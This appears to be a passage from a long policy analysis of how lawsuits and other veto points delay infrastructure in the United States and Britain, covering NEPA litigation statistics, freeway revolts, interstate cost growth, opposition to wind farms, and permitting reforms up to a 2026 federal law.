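| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Pipelines | 18 | 56% | 2.1 years |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 years |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |

Bennon and Wilson give 50 per cent for pipelines in their text but 56 per cent in their table, a difference of one project. Many of the groups are small. The wind figure, for example, is five projects out of 13. Solar was the only type with a statistically significant link to lawsuits after they controlled for other project features.

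Energy projects had shorter reviews than highways but more lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson think private money explains part of the difference. A solar developer has its own capital at risk during the review, so it may prefer to finish quickly and defend the review in court if sued. A highway department spends public money and can keep revising its study until opponents have less to challenge. Ruple and Race also found that federal agencies with faster reviews were sued more often, but they had too few agencies to rule out chance.

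By autumn 2022, 47 per cent of the 355 projects were operating, 24 per cent were under construction and 16 per cent were still in planning. Sponsors had cancelled 14 per cent. The cancellation rate was higher for solar (32 per cent) and wind (31 per cent), although developers had completed more than half of the projects of each type. Sponsors had cancelled only 6 per cent of new highways, but 65 per cent were still in planning or construction, so some may still fail.

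Bennon and Wilson found that sponsors were more likely to cancel projects that had been challenged in court, even after controlling for project type, but this does not show that the lawsuits caused the cancellations. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a report from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, followed 12 solar projects that faced lawsuits after completing impact statements. Four of them failed, and lawsuits caused or contributed to two of those failures. The developer of the third gave up for economic reasons, and the fourth could not get a permit from California's wildlife department.

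### Why one side says 0.22 per cent and the other 28

People who think lawsuits are a minor burden often cite Ruple and Race's finding that opponents challenge only 0.22 per cent of NEPA decisions, while those who want to limit lawsuits cite Bennon and Wilson's 28 per cent. Both figures can be right because they are shares of different totals.

Ruple and Race counted 1,499 NEPA lawsuits between 2001 and 2013, or about 115 a year. Nobody keeps a full count of NEPA reviews, so they estimated it from the 513 draft and final impact statements that agencies produced each year. GAO had estimated that impact statements made up about 1 per cent of all reviews, which implies about 51,300 reviews a year and a litigation rate of 0.22 per cent. This rate is rough because it depends on GAO's estimate. If impact statements were only half of 1 per cent of reviews, there would be twice as many reviews and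 the litigation rate would be 0.11 per cent.

About 95 per cent of those reviews were categorical exclusions for minor actions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* (2025), which argues for easier permitting, points out that these actions include federal hiring and picnics. Hardly anyone sues over such reviews, so counting them lowers the overall rate of lawsuits.

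Leaving out the minor reviews closes most of the gap. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* examined more than 1,400 court cases and found that impact statements accounted for 37 per cent of trial court rulings. If the same share applies to Ruple and Race's 115 lawsuits a year, opponents challenged about 43 impact statements annually. Agencies finished 239 a year, so about 18 per cent would have been challenged, roughly 80 times the original figure.

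This calculation combines data from different periods, but other estimates are similar. Ruple and Race found that courts ruled on the adequacy of 16.1 per cent of final impact statements and, in the years with data on outcomes, held 6.9 per cent inadequate. Bennon and Wilson cite an estimate by the law professors David Adelman and Robert Glicksman that opponents challenged about 20 per cent.

Part of the remaining difference arises because Bennon and Wilson included 11 projects whose opponents made no NEPA claim and looked for cases that ended without a ruling. Without those 11 projects, their rate falls to 25 per cent. Their choice of industries probably does not explain the rest, because highways made up more than a quarter of the sample and the Federal Highway Administration faced only about a third as many lawsuits as its share of impact statements would predict.

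The 0.22 per cent figure measures how often federal decisions of any kind end up in court under NEPA. Bennon and Wilson's figures are a better guide to the risk for a pipeline or a solar farm on federal land, but they do not apply to infrastructure in general. Resources for the Future found lawsuits against only three of 41 renewable projects (7 per cent) that had gone through the shorter environmental assessment. Many solar and wind farms on private land need no federal review at all. Resources, the institute's magazine, reports that projects reviewed under NEPA supplied only a small fraction of the wind and solar capacity added between 2010 and 2023. Bennon and Wilson's figures therefore do not show that two-thirds of all American solar farms face lawsuits.

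### How long the cases last and who wins

In the Breakthrough Institute's larger study, the median project spent 19 months in court, and 7 per cent spent more than six years. Opponents typically filed their first suit within six months of the final approval. Non-profits took part in 75 per cent of the judgments, and one group appeared in 28 per cent of the rulings on energy projects. Forest management attracted more cases than any other activity, so the overall figures are not mainly about infrastructure.

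An earlier report by the Breakthrough Institute covered 387 appeals decided between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. The institute also claims that litigation delayed energy projects by 3.9 years on average. But four of the 12 solar projects that Resources for the Future studied opened before the appeals courts had finished. A case can therefore last much longer than the delay it causes.

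Appeals are also a misleading guide to lawsuits as a whole, because many cases settle or end in the trial court. Eric Biber, a law professor, criticised the first Breakthrough report for this reason on the blog Legal Planet. The second report added trial court cases, but only those with decisions in a legal database. In a 2025 post on the same blog, *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact*, Biber argues that cases missing from the database may have ended sooner, so the report may overstate how long lawsuits last.

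In the larger study, judges found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to correct it in 26 per cent of rulings. The Breakthrough Institute treats the low success rate as a sign that many lawsuits obstruct projects without improving them. Biber replies that a success rate is weak evidence about the merits of the cases unless one also knows what they cost. If a lawsuit costs 20 and winning is worth 100 to the plaintiff, suing is worthwhile at any chance of success above one in five, even if the plaintiff gains nothing from delay. If delay is worth 15 whether or not the plaintiff wins, a chance above one in 20 is enough. A success rate of 26 per cent could therefore come from plaintiffs who want to win, plaintiffs who want delay, or a mixture.

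Counting wins can also hide changes that a lawsuit forces before the final ruling. In 2013 an environmental group sued over the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of forest in California to reduce wildfire risk. In 2017 a judge ruled that the agency had not properly studied the effects on the northern spotted owl, and halted the work. The agency supplied more information, the judge lifted the order in 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in 2019. A count of appeals would record this as a win for the agency, although the lawsuit had forced it to do more analysis. In 2020 a huge wildfire burned the whole area before the project had properly begun. The Breakthrough Institute admits that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire.

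### Wind and solar projects before and after review

Resources for the Future has also studied wind and solar projects of at least 20 megawatts that completed federal reviews between 2009 and 2023. About 60 per cent of those that needed an impact statement finished the formal process within two years. Solar reviews took 27 months on average and wind reviews 45 months, compared with 54 months for impact statements of all kinds.

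The whole process took much longer. Of 16 solar projects with a known starting date, such as the date of a lease application, none was operating within five years, and four took more than eight. Three of ten wind projects were operating within five years. Eleven of 24 solar projects and six of 14 wind projects took more than four years to build and open after the agency's decision. Resources attributes some of this time to developers' financial problems and suggests that they also struggled to connect to the grid.

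However, some of the time spent outside the formal review may still be related to it. The official review period starts when the agency announces that it will prepare a statement, and a developer may already have spent months on surveys for that statement. Lawsuits usually come after the period ends. Opponents challenged 12 of 32 solar projects and eight of 16 wind projects, and Resources for the Future concludes that court cases helped to end three renewable projects and seriously delayed six more. One of the six, a geothermal plant in California, lost about seven years to a case over its state air permit and the work of replacing that permit.

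Wind and solar projects that faced lawsuits took an average of 41.2 months to open after the federal decision, compared with 40.9 months for those that didn't. But wind projects that faced lawsuits took about 16 months longer than other wind projects, while solar projects that faced lawsuits took about 15 months less than other solar projects.

The deadline for federal loan guarantees may explain both the lawsuits against solar projects and their quick construction. Developers had to start construction by 30 September 2011 to qualify, so a federal programme hurried selected projects through review. Opponents sued over ten of these projects, complaining that agencies had rushed the studies and failed to consult tribes properly. This explanation is more plausible than the lawsuits having sped up construction. The averages also leave out projects that never opened, including those that lawsuits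 helped to end.

Lawsuits against the Bureau of Land Management, which approved most of these projects, almost stopped after January 2014. Resources for the Future describes only one later case, a tribal challenge to a redesigned solar farm in December 2014. Opponents may have given up on courts that usually ruled against them, or negotiated better terms. Developers may also have learned to avoid sensitive sites. The decline in lawsuits helps explain why Resources for the Future found lawsuits against 38 per cent of solar projects with impact statements, while Bennon and Wilson, whose data end in 2018, found them against 64 per cent.

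### National projects in Britain

In England and Wales, ministers approve power stations, major roads and other nationally significant projects through a development consent order, which combines many permissions in one. Opponents usually have six weeks to ask the High Court for a judicial review. *Regulatory trends nationally significant infrastructure projects*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, estimates that about a quarter of these orders have been challenged and that only four challenges have succeeded. *Inside infrastructure judicial review and UK major projects*, by the law firm Freshfields, counts 30 challenges since 2008, which makes the success rate about 13 per cent.

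*Are Judicial Reviews in the Planning Court Taking Too Long* (Guy, 2026) gives a slightly higher count of 34 claims between 2008 and 2024, taken from an independent review by the planning barrister Lord Banner. Official statistics record 2,656 judicial reviews across all planning decisions between 2014 and 2025. As in America, the choice of denominator matters, because national projects account for only about one in a hundred planning cases, but any one project has a substantial chance of ending up in court.

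A legal challenge takes about 16 months on average to conclude, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* (2026). If a quarter of approved projects were each delayed by 16 months, the average delay across all approved projects would be four months. Most would have no delay, while a few could be delayed by more than 16 months if the case made them miss a financing or construction deadline. The ministry has much less evidence about smaller projects. It says it is "not yet clear" how far lawsuits delay developments approved under other planning laws, and it asked the public for evidence in July 2026.

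### Longer studies and missing projects

Time in court seems to account for a fairly small part of the wait in the United States. If every project with a lawsuit in Bennon and Wilson's sample had been halted for 23 months, the delay would average about six months across all 355 projects, compared with 54 months for an average impact statement. If lawsuits are a major cause of delay, much of their effect must come from agencies lengthening their studies to prepare for court.

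Some evidence suggests that agencies write longer environmental reviews to guard against lawsuits. Final impact statements averaged 661 pages between 2013 and 2018, plus 1,042 pages of appendices, well above the 150 to 300 pages that federal guidance had recommended since 1978. Bennon and Wilson cite a 2010 survey in which Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether to write an impact statement. Lawsuits can therefore have a large effect on reviews even when few are filed. But nobody has measured how many of the extra pages served only to satisfy a judge and how many helped officials make a better decision.

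It is equally hard to know whether a project that faced a lawsuit would have been slow without one. A power line through a national park is likely to need a long study, a difficult route and several rounds of negotiation, and to attract a lawsuit. Bennon and Wilson found more lawsuits against projects that had needed a supplementary impact statement. They doubt that the extra study caused the lawsuits, and think agencies wrote it because the agencies already expected trouble. Anyone who compares projects with and without lawsuits will therefore tend to blame the lawsuits for some difficulties that came before them.

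Biber recommends choosing an important type of project, such as transmission lines, and following every proposal from the start. This would include projects that developers abandon during the review. Bennon and Wilson's sample omits those projects because it includes only ones with a finished impact statement. Biber's approach would still miss projects that developers never proposed because they feared a lawsuit.

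Liu, who estimated the roughly 4 per cent reduction in new renewable projects from past lawsuits cited above, tried to correct for part of this problem with a model of developers' decisions. Places with strong wind or good grid connections may attract many developers and many lawsuits, so a simple comparison can make lawsuits look harmless. In the model, the unmeasured factors behind new projects and those behind lawsuits were strongly correlated in this way, at 0.73.

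Liu estimates that permitting costs a typical profitable project about $4.4 million, or 6 per cent of its net profit, but more than 40 per cent for the worst-affected tenth of projects. A history of lawsuits in the area adds about $670,000, and local zoning rules add $2.29 million. These estimates depend on assumptions about what developers expect to earn. Liu also counts a project as soon as its developer asks to connect to the grid, so we can't tell from the model how many of the projects deterred by permitting would have been built.

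## Who uses these powers, and what do they gain besides delay?

Liu estimates what permitting costs developers, but not the harm it spares people who would have lived beside the projects. From the 1950s, residents of American cities used protests, hearings and lawsuits to fight new freeways, and economists have since tried to measure both the harm that freeways did and how much objections added to the freeways' cost.

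### The freeway revolts

In 1956 Congress agreed to pay most of the cost of an interstate highway network of about 41,000 miles. Engineers chose the early routes with little opposition and planned for several freeways to meet near the centre of each city. Protests then spread to at least 50 cities, according to *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. A federal survey recorded 123 separate revolts between October 1967 and June 1968. Congress gradually gave residents more influence by requiring public hearings and reviews of a road's economic, environmental and historical effects.

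Some protesters stopped a road, as Jane Jacobs and her neighbours did with the Lower Manhattan Expressway in New York. Others got a different route. Nobody kept systematic records of where and when people objected, so Brinkman and Lin compared the finished freeways with a 1955 federal plan for 50 cities. For each neighbourhood, they measured the distance to the nearest planned freeway and to the nearest completed one. If builders had followed the plan exactly, the correlation between the two distances would have been 1. It was above 0.95 for the freeways that opened in 1955–57 but had fallen to 0.86 by 1993. Within ten miles of city centres, it fell from 0.85 to 0.68.

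Builders kept fairly close to the plan overall and departed from it most in central areas, where the protests were concentrated. They could have changed routes for reasons other than the protests, but Brinkman and Lin found little evidence for the ones they considered.

The changes did not help everyone. A protest that moves a road instead of stopping it may shift the harm to another neighbourhood, and later freeways increasingly ran through neighbourhoods that had been less densely populated, more Black and less educated. Cheaper land may partly explain this, but residents there may also have been less able to use the new hearings and reviews.

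### The highway through Overton Park

Officials in Memphis, Tennessee, wanted to run Interstate 40 through Overton Park, a 342-acre park with a zoo, a golf course and 170 acres of forest. The six-lane road would have destroyed 26 acres and cut the zoo off from the rest of the park. Residents and conservation groups sued and won in the Supreme Court in *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), with Justice Marshall writing the opinion.

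Two recent laws barred the transport secretary from funding a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. These laws went further than NEPA, which requires only a study. The secretary approved the road in 1969 without explaining why it could not go around the park or through a tunnel, as objectors had proposed.

The government argued that the word "prudent" allowed the secretary to weigh the park against the cost and disruption of other routes. Marshall replied that a park would nearly always lose that comparison, because the public already owns the land and nobody has to leave home. Suppose a road through a park costs 10 and a detour costs 15. If the lost parkland is worth 8 to its visitors, the detour is better for the public, even though it costs the highway budget more. Marshall concluded that Congress meant to give parks special protection, so the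 secretary could approve the road only if the alternatives presented "unique problems". This rule corrects for a cost missing from the budget, but it could also force a detour whose extra cost exceeds the value of the parkland.

The justices sent the case back without deciding whether the road was lawful. Officials had defended it with statements written for the lawsuit, and the justices wanted a judge to examine the records the secretary had when he made the decision. Tennessee never built the road through the park, and Interstate 40 now goes around the north of the city.

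### What a freeway does to its neighbours

Freeways make commuting easier across a region, but they bring noise and pollution to the people beside them and cut streets in two. People near a city centre already live close to many jobs, so they gain less from faster travel. Brinkman and Lin found that in 64 metropolitan areas, central neighbourhoods next to freeways declined between 1950 and 2010 relative to those farther away. If anything, planners had picked areas with better prospects, so their choice of route does not seem to explain the decline.

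Brinkman and Lin then used a model of Chicago in 2000 to estimate the harm. They found that a neighbourhood's quality of life was 18 per cent lower right beside a freeway, and that 95 per cent of this effect had disappeared at 2.4 miles. If the effect fades exponentially, the loss at a distance of *d* miles is

18 × 0.05<sup>*d*/2.4</sup> per cent,

or about 10 per cent at half a mile and 5 per cent at one mile.

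Removing all this harm while keeping the faster commutes would be worth about 5 per cent of income to residents. About half of the gain would come from making short trips across the freeway as easy as they were before.

A cancelled freeway saves nobody any time, so the 5 per cent does not measure the value of cancelling the freeways. Brinkman and Lin think freeways probably brought net benefits to whole regions or the country, but their results suggest objectors near city centres often had a good case for moving a road farther out or putting it underground.

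### Why a mile of interstate became so expensive

Such changes cost money. Brooks and Liscow (2021), in *Infrastructure Costs*, report that spending per new mile of interstate, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. (Their averages of $8.5 million in 1958–63 and about $24.5 million in the mid-1980s imply slightly less than a tripling.) Interstates suit this comparison because the states were all building roughly the same product to federal standards.

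The increase in spending per mile hardly changed when Brooks and Liscow allowed for the slope of the land, rivers and wetlands, population density and differences between states. This is evidence against the explanation that spending rose because states built the easy sections first. Spending was $6.8 million a mile higher after 1970 than before, or $5.9 million higher after allowing for the three geographic factors.

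To estimate how much of the $5.9 million a factor *X* could explain, they calculated

*β*<sub>before</sub> × (*X*<sub>after</sub> − *X*<sub>before</sub>),

where *β*<sub>before</sub> is the extra spending that went with each unit of *X* before 1970. Suppose roads cost $0.2 million more per mile for every extra $1,000 of local income, and incomes then rose by $9,000. Income would explain $1.8 million of the increase.

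| Factor | Share of the increase explained |
|---|---|
| Construction wages and payroll | 6% |
| Family income | 31% |
| Home values | 51% |
| Income and home values together | 53% |
| Land-use court cases per person | 38% |
| Income, home values and court cases together | 65% |

The figure for wages is too small to distinguish from zero. The prices of materials such as concrete and steel rose far too little to account for the increase. Land is also an unlikely explanation, because land and preliminary engineering together never took more than 28 per cent of a year's spending, and their share fell over time. States were therefore mostly building more per mile of road, such as extra bridges and walls.

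Brooks and Liscow suggest that one reason was "citizen voice", their term for the new laws, court rulings and campaign groups that gave residents more influence from the late 1960s, including NEPA and the *Overton Park* decision. The court cases in the table are their most direct test, but a crude one, because the count includes every case that contains the phrase "land use", whether or not it concerned a highway. Adding these cases to income and home values raises the explained share by only 12 percentage points. The paper is also inconsistent, since its introduction says that litigation explains about a quarter of the increase, not 38 per cent.

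A second test found no significant link between local income and the cost of a road before 1970, but a strong one afterwards. This would make sense if wealthier residents had gained new ways to press their demands. But it fits poorly with the table, where the explanation for 31 per cent of the increase depends on the link before 1970. Brooks and Liscow acknowledge that the two methods give different results.

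The roads also changed. Noise walls were almost unknown before the early 1970s and then spread steadily. The share of miles with an elevated section rose by 28 per cent, and routes became less direct. Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit shows how objectors could bring about such changes. The state built one section in the 1960s with little resistance. The next section, in the 1980s, would have split a largely Jewish community, and residents fought it for decades. The state eventually put the whole section below ground level, built three 700-foot plazas over it, added noise walls and footpaths, and hired a rabbi as a consultant. This section cost three times as much as the first.

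The federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost of interstates, so a state paid only $1 million for a requested change that cost $10 million. It might agree even if the change was worth only $2 million to residents. The federal share stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain why costs rose when they did, but it may explain why states agreed to such expensive changes.

Brooks and Liscow admit that it is unclear whether the extra money was well spent. A noise wall costs about $2 million a mile, so with 200 homes along that mile, it is worthwhile if it benefits each home by more than $10,000. That is plausible in a suburb and much less so on farmland. But even a wall along every mile would account for only about an eighth of the $16 million increase. Tunnels and sunken roads cost far more, and their benefits are harder to estimate.

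### Who objects to wind and solar farms

Wind farms attract objectors too, though most never face an organised campaign. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) used almost 36,000 newspaper articles to study projects from 2000 to 2016, and found opposition to 17 per cent of 1,184 American projects and 18 per cent of 231 Canadian ones. A project counted as opposed if at least three articles described protests, lawsuits, attempts to block it through legislation or permitting, or hostile letters to the editor. The American share rose from 13 per cent in the first half of the period to 19 per cent in the second. These figures may be too low, because the American data include few projects that developers abandoned early, and newspapers will have missed some disputes.

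In the United States, opposed projects were in areas that were on average 89 per cent white and 6 per cent Hispanic, compared with 81 per cent and 13 per cent for other projects. Household income was almost the same in both groups, so the study doesn't show that American opponents came from unusually rich places. In Canada, opposed projects were in richer areas, with a median household income of $73,000 compared with $67,000, but race made no clear difference because nearly all the areas were overwhelmingly white.

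Stokes and colleagues argue that blocking a wind farm in a white or wealthy area keeps fossil-fuel plants running near poorer and minority communities. This is plausible, but they did not link any delayed wind farm to a particular plant. Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* reports that experts disagree about how much the racial pattern matters.

Few people seem to take part in the protests. Among articles that gave a number, the median was 23 protesters in the United States and 34 in Canada. Polls typically find that more than 80 per cent of Americans support expanding wind power. A protest may represent many neighbours who stayed at home, but a small group can also go to court without showing that anyone else agrees. Opponents used the courts against 68 per cent of the opposed American projects.

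People may object less when they share the profits. Figures from Stokes and colleagues imply that about 12 per cent of American wind projects with some community ownership met opposition, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. However, communities that invest in a wind farm may have supported it from the start.

*Sources of opposition to renewable energy projects in the United States* (Susskind, Chun and colleagues, 2022) covers 53 wind, solar and geothermal projects in 28 states that opponents or other obstacles delayed or blocked between 2008 and 2021. Developers permanently cancelled 49 per cent of them, 34 per cent had serious delays and difficulty getting permits, and 26 per cent resumed after a halt of months or years (some projects fall into more than one group). Together, the delayed and cancelled projects could have supplied almost 4,600 megawatts. Because the study included only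 troubled projects, the 49 per cent is not a cancellation rate for renewable projects in general.

People had many reasons for opposition besides the view. NRDC's *A Way Forward Toward Reducing Local Opposition to Renewables* lists the seven the study identified: environmental harm, land and property values, health and safety, unfair procedures, disregard for tribal rights, disputes between governments, and problems with finance and revenue. More than 79 per cent of the cases involved several concerns, according to a summary on the website of Susskind and colleagues' clinic at MIT. A developer who offers to compensate neighbours for lower house prices may therefore still face opposition from a tribe that nobody consulted.

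### Competitors among the objectors

Some objectors want to keep a rival out of the market. If an established company earns 50 more a year without a new competitor, a two-year delay is worth 100 to it, even if its lawsuit fails. Victorian railway companies openly opposed one another's bills, and the council in Barrow-in-Furness, which owned the town's gasworks, resisted an electricity company.

A modern company can fund a local group instead, which makes its role harder to see. Stokes and colleagues cite investigations that found many small groups opposing American wind farms receive money from fossil-fuel companies through think tanks. They did not test this themselves, and they say newspaper reports on particular projects rarely mention such funding.

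The oil and gas heir William Koch paid for much of the campaign against Cape Wind, a documented case of opposition funded by someone with ties to a competing industry. But his background does not prove that he was protecting a business, and many of his allies on Cape Cod had no stake in fossil fuels.

### Do objections improve projects?

Lawsuits expose mistakes, such as the inadequate seabed surveys for Cape Wind. In about a quarter of the NEPA rulings in the Breakthrough Institute's larger study, judges found legal flaws.

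A legal flaw does not always mean that a project was a bad idea, and an agency can correct its study without changing what it builds. But court rulings don't record any improvements that officials make earlier because they expect a lawsuit.

Stopping a project can also cause environmental harm. Judges halted work in nearly one in four rulings on plans to clear flammable vegetation from fire-prone areas. NEPA lawsuits seldom concern fairness to poor or minority communities. According to the Breakthrough Institute, which wants to limit such lawsuits, fewer than 6 per cent of the rulings involved a challenge to an environmental justice analysis or a demand for one.

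There is little evidence on whether review leads to better projects overall. The freeway studies come closest, but Brinkman and Lin measured the harm freeways do rather than the benefit of each protest, and Brooks and Liscow measured spending without valuing what it bought. A better test would compare similar projects with and without a review or a lawsuit, and count both the damage avoided and the benefits lost.

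It would also help to know how much developers could achieve by consulting people before anyone has a reason to sue. The MIT summary recommends early consultation to reduce delay and opposition. But all 53 projects in the study had run into trouble, so the study cannot show how often early consultation prevents a dispute.

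## How have governments removed veto points, and did building speed up?

Early consultation leaves every veto point in place, but governments that wanted to speed up building have also weakened veto points by setting deadlines, overriding local authorities, limiting lawsuits and passing laws to approve individual projects. Some stalled projects then went ahead. It is harder to show that building became faster in general, and the broadest American reform became law only in December 2026.

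### New York's long wait over Concorde

In February 1976 the US transport secretary allowed British Airways and Air France to fly the supersonic airliner Concorde to Washington and New York for a 16-month trial. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs Kennedy airport, banned the aircraft in March while it studied the noise. Flights to Washington began in May, but the Port Authority kept extending its ban.

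The airlines sued, and the case reached a federal appeals court twice in 1977 as *British Airways v. Port Authority*. In June the court ruled that federal approval had not preempted the Port Authority's power over noise, but that the agency had to use this power reasonably and without discrimination. The airlines had evidence that Concorde could meet the airport's existing noise limit, and the Port Authority had gone more than a year without setting a new one. In September the court upheld an order ending the ban, and flights to New York began on 22 November.

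The court ruled that the Port Authority could no longer keep Concorde out by delaying a decision, but left it free to set a stricter noise limit for all aircraft. Concorde could fly until the Port Authority set such a limit, so further delay no longer helped the objectors. The ruling opened a route about 21 months after federal approval, but it did not make the aircraft a commercial success, and British Airways and Air France remained the only buyers.

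### Deadlines for phone masts

The judges in the Concorde case had to decide for themselves how long a delay was too long. Congress left the same question open in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which kept phone masts under local planning control but told local authorities to decide applications "within a reasonable period of time". The Act also barred them from shutting out mobile service altogether, or rejecting a mast because of radio emissions that met federal limits.

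In 2009 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defined a reasonable period for councils to decide as 90 days for an antenna added to an existing structure and 150 days for a new mast. If a council misses the deadline, the company can sue it for failing to act, as Rinehart explains. In 2013 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's authority to set these limits.

A right to sue is weaker than automatic approval, because the company may have to wait for a judge after waiting for the council. In 2014 the FCC introduced automatic approval for minor changes to existing masts if the council had not decided within 60 days. In 2018 it set deadlines of 60 and 90 days for the small antennas used in 5G networks, but did not make approval automatic when a council missed them.

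The industry had a backlog before the first deadlines. Its trade association, CTIA, told the FCC that about 3,300 applications were pending, and that some 760 of them had waited more than a year and 180 more than three years. But a count of pending cases exaggerates how often applications are slow. Suppose a council receives ten applications a month, decides nine of them in one month each and takes 20 months to decide the tenth. At any moment, nine quick cases and 20 slow ones will be pending, so 69 per cent of the backlog will be slow, although only 10 per cent of applications are.

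CTIA's figures also come from before the deadlines, so they cannot show how much time the deadlines saved. A rise in the number of antennas after 2018 would not show this either, because companies were starting to build 5G networks, which need many more antennas.

### The 2023 deadlines for environmental reviews

Congress applied the same idea to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which set the one- and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews and wrote existing regulatory page limits into law. An agency could still extend a deadline in consultation with the applicant, and an applicant who needed the agency's goodwill had little reason to refuse.

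The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a pro-business group, argues that such caveats gave the two-year deadline little effect, as one company found when it tried to enforce it. *House Committee Advances SPEED Act* (Morales, 2025) reports that a House committee also concluded, in a memo, that the amendments had achieved less than Congress intended. The committee was promoting a further bill at the time, so it had reason to stress the amendments' shortcomings. Neither source compares how long reviews took before and after 2023.

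Even a strict deadline might save less time than it appears to, because an agency under pressure can ask for more surveys before it announces the review and the time limit begins.

### The Mountain Valley Pipeline

The 2023 Act also ended the dispute over the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries gas 303 miles from West Virginia to southern Virginia. Federal regulators approved it in October 2017, and its owners expected to finish in late 2018 for about $3.5 billion. A federal appeals court then twice annulled permission to cross a national forest, and rulings against other permits also held up the work.

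In section 324 of the Act, Congress approved the pipeline's remaining federal permits and ordered the Army Corps of Engineers to issue any missing permits within 21 days. It also barred courts from reviewing those permits. Opponents could still challenge section 324 itself, but only in the D.C. Circuit. The appeals court that had annulled the earlier permits halted construction again in July 2023, and the Supreme Court lifted the halt later that month. Gas began to flow in June 2024, a year after the Act. By then the cost had risen to nearly $8 billion.

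This is strong evidence that removing a veto point can speed up a particular project, because the permits were the main obstacle. But workers had already laid most of the pipe, so Congress could not expect the same result from a project that still lacked money, customers or a finished design. The quick finish also does not show whether the courts were right about the damage to forests and streams.

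Section 324 resembled the private acts that Parliament passed for railways, except that a railway's opponents could call witnesses before a committee. Congress attached the pipeline's approval to an urgent bill suspending the federal debt limit, which left little opportunity to debate the route. Congress would struggle to approve hundreds of projects this way.

### Judges after *Seven County*

The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Utah railway, *Seven County*, affects every project that needs a NEPA review. It requires judges to defer to agencies and lets an agency leave out of its review the effects of separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and of projects it has no power to control. Lower courts have followed the ruling closely. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviews dozens of later decisions, and agencies won more than 80 per cent of them. Some judges accepted limits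 on the scope of a study even though the agency had never explained those limits. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts have also applied the ruling to shorter environmental assessments.

Agencies appear to have won a much larger share of appeals after *Seven County*. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, gives results for 31 appeals decided that year. Its figures imply that agencies won 11 of 19 cases outright before the ruling and 11 of 12 afterwards, with a partial win in the twelfth. The energy regulator FERC won all its cases that year, four before the ruling and four after. Without FERC, agencies won seven of 15 before and seven of eight after, so its record does not explain the difference.

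But agencies had won about 80 per cent of NEPA appeals over the previous decade, so early 2025 may have been an unusually bad period for them. With only 12 later cases, it is too soon to say how much their long-run success rate has risen.

The ruling also affects what happens when an agency loses. Courts now often send a faulty study back for correction and leave the approval in force. By March 2026, only three lower courts had annulled an agency's action since the ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). In one case WilmerHale describes, a court in Washington state annulled a Forest Service study because its maps and plans were too vague for the public to comment on properly. In another, a court in Alaska found that the Forest Service had defined a project's purpose so narrowly that it had effectively chosen the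 outcome in advance.

Opponents have kept suing, and WilmerHale expects them to rely more on other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act. It is unclear whether developers are building more. *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later* (Goldberg, May 2026) reported that cautious business sentiment had left the ruling's effect on projects untested. The benefit will also take time to appear if lawsuits delay projects mainly by making agencies write longer studies, because most of the studies now in court predate the ruling.

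### Fewer attempts at judicial review in Britain

Britain's Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 reduces the number of times opponents of a nationally significant project can seek the permission they need to bring a judicial review. Previously, they could ask a High Court judge in writing, ask again at a hearing if refused, and then try the Court of Appeal. The Act removes the written stage, which leaves two attempts. If the judge at the hearing finds the claim totally without merit, the claimant cannot appeal and so gets only one.

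The average saving is likely to be small, because a claim that obtains permission still goes to a full hearing. Suppose opponents challenge a quarter of approved projects, and the Act saves three months in half of those cases. The average saving across all approved projects is then

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.375 months,

or about 11 days. For a developer whose bank will not lend until the case is over, three months could matter far more. The Act received royal assent only in December 2025, so there has been little time for a trend to emerge.

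### The American permitting law of 2026

In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would have let agencies extend a NEPA deadline only if the applicant agreed. The bill stalled in the Senate. In September 2026 four senators from both parties introduced a broader bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176, as Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* reports. President Trump signed it two days later.

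The main changes to lawsuits and deadlines, as Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) sets them out from the Senate's text, are these:

| | Before | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for most NEPA lawsuits | Six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue under NEPA | People with standing | People who show direct harm and raised the issue in detailed comments |
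| If the study breaks NEPA | A judge can annul the approval or halt the project | The agency has 180 days to correct the study, and work can continue |
| Main decision after an impact statement | No general deadline | 45 days |
| Other federal permits after the review | No general deadline | 90 or 120 days |

The shorter time limit may change fewer cases than expected, because opponents already tended to file their first suit within six months of approval, and most would need to move only a little faster. Lenders gain more, since they no longer have to allow for a new NEPA suit several years into a loan.

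The limit on remedies is a bigger change. Under the new Act, the inadequate seabed surveys could not have stopped Cape Wind's construction, and BOEM would have had 180 days to correct the study, a task that took it more than a year. But the court that faulted the surveys also annulled the government's statement on endangered birds, and the Act still lets judges halt a project for breaking the Endangered Species Act. The new rules would probably not have saved Cape Wind anyway, because it had lost its customers before that ruling.

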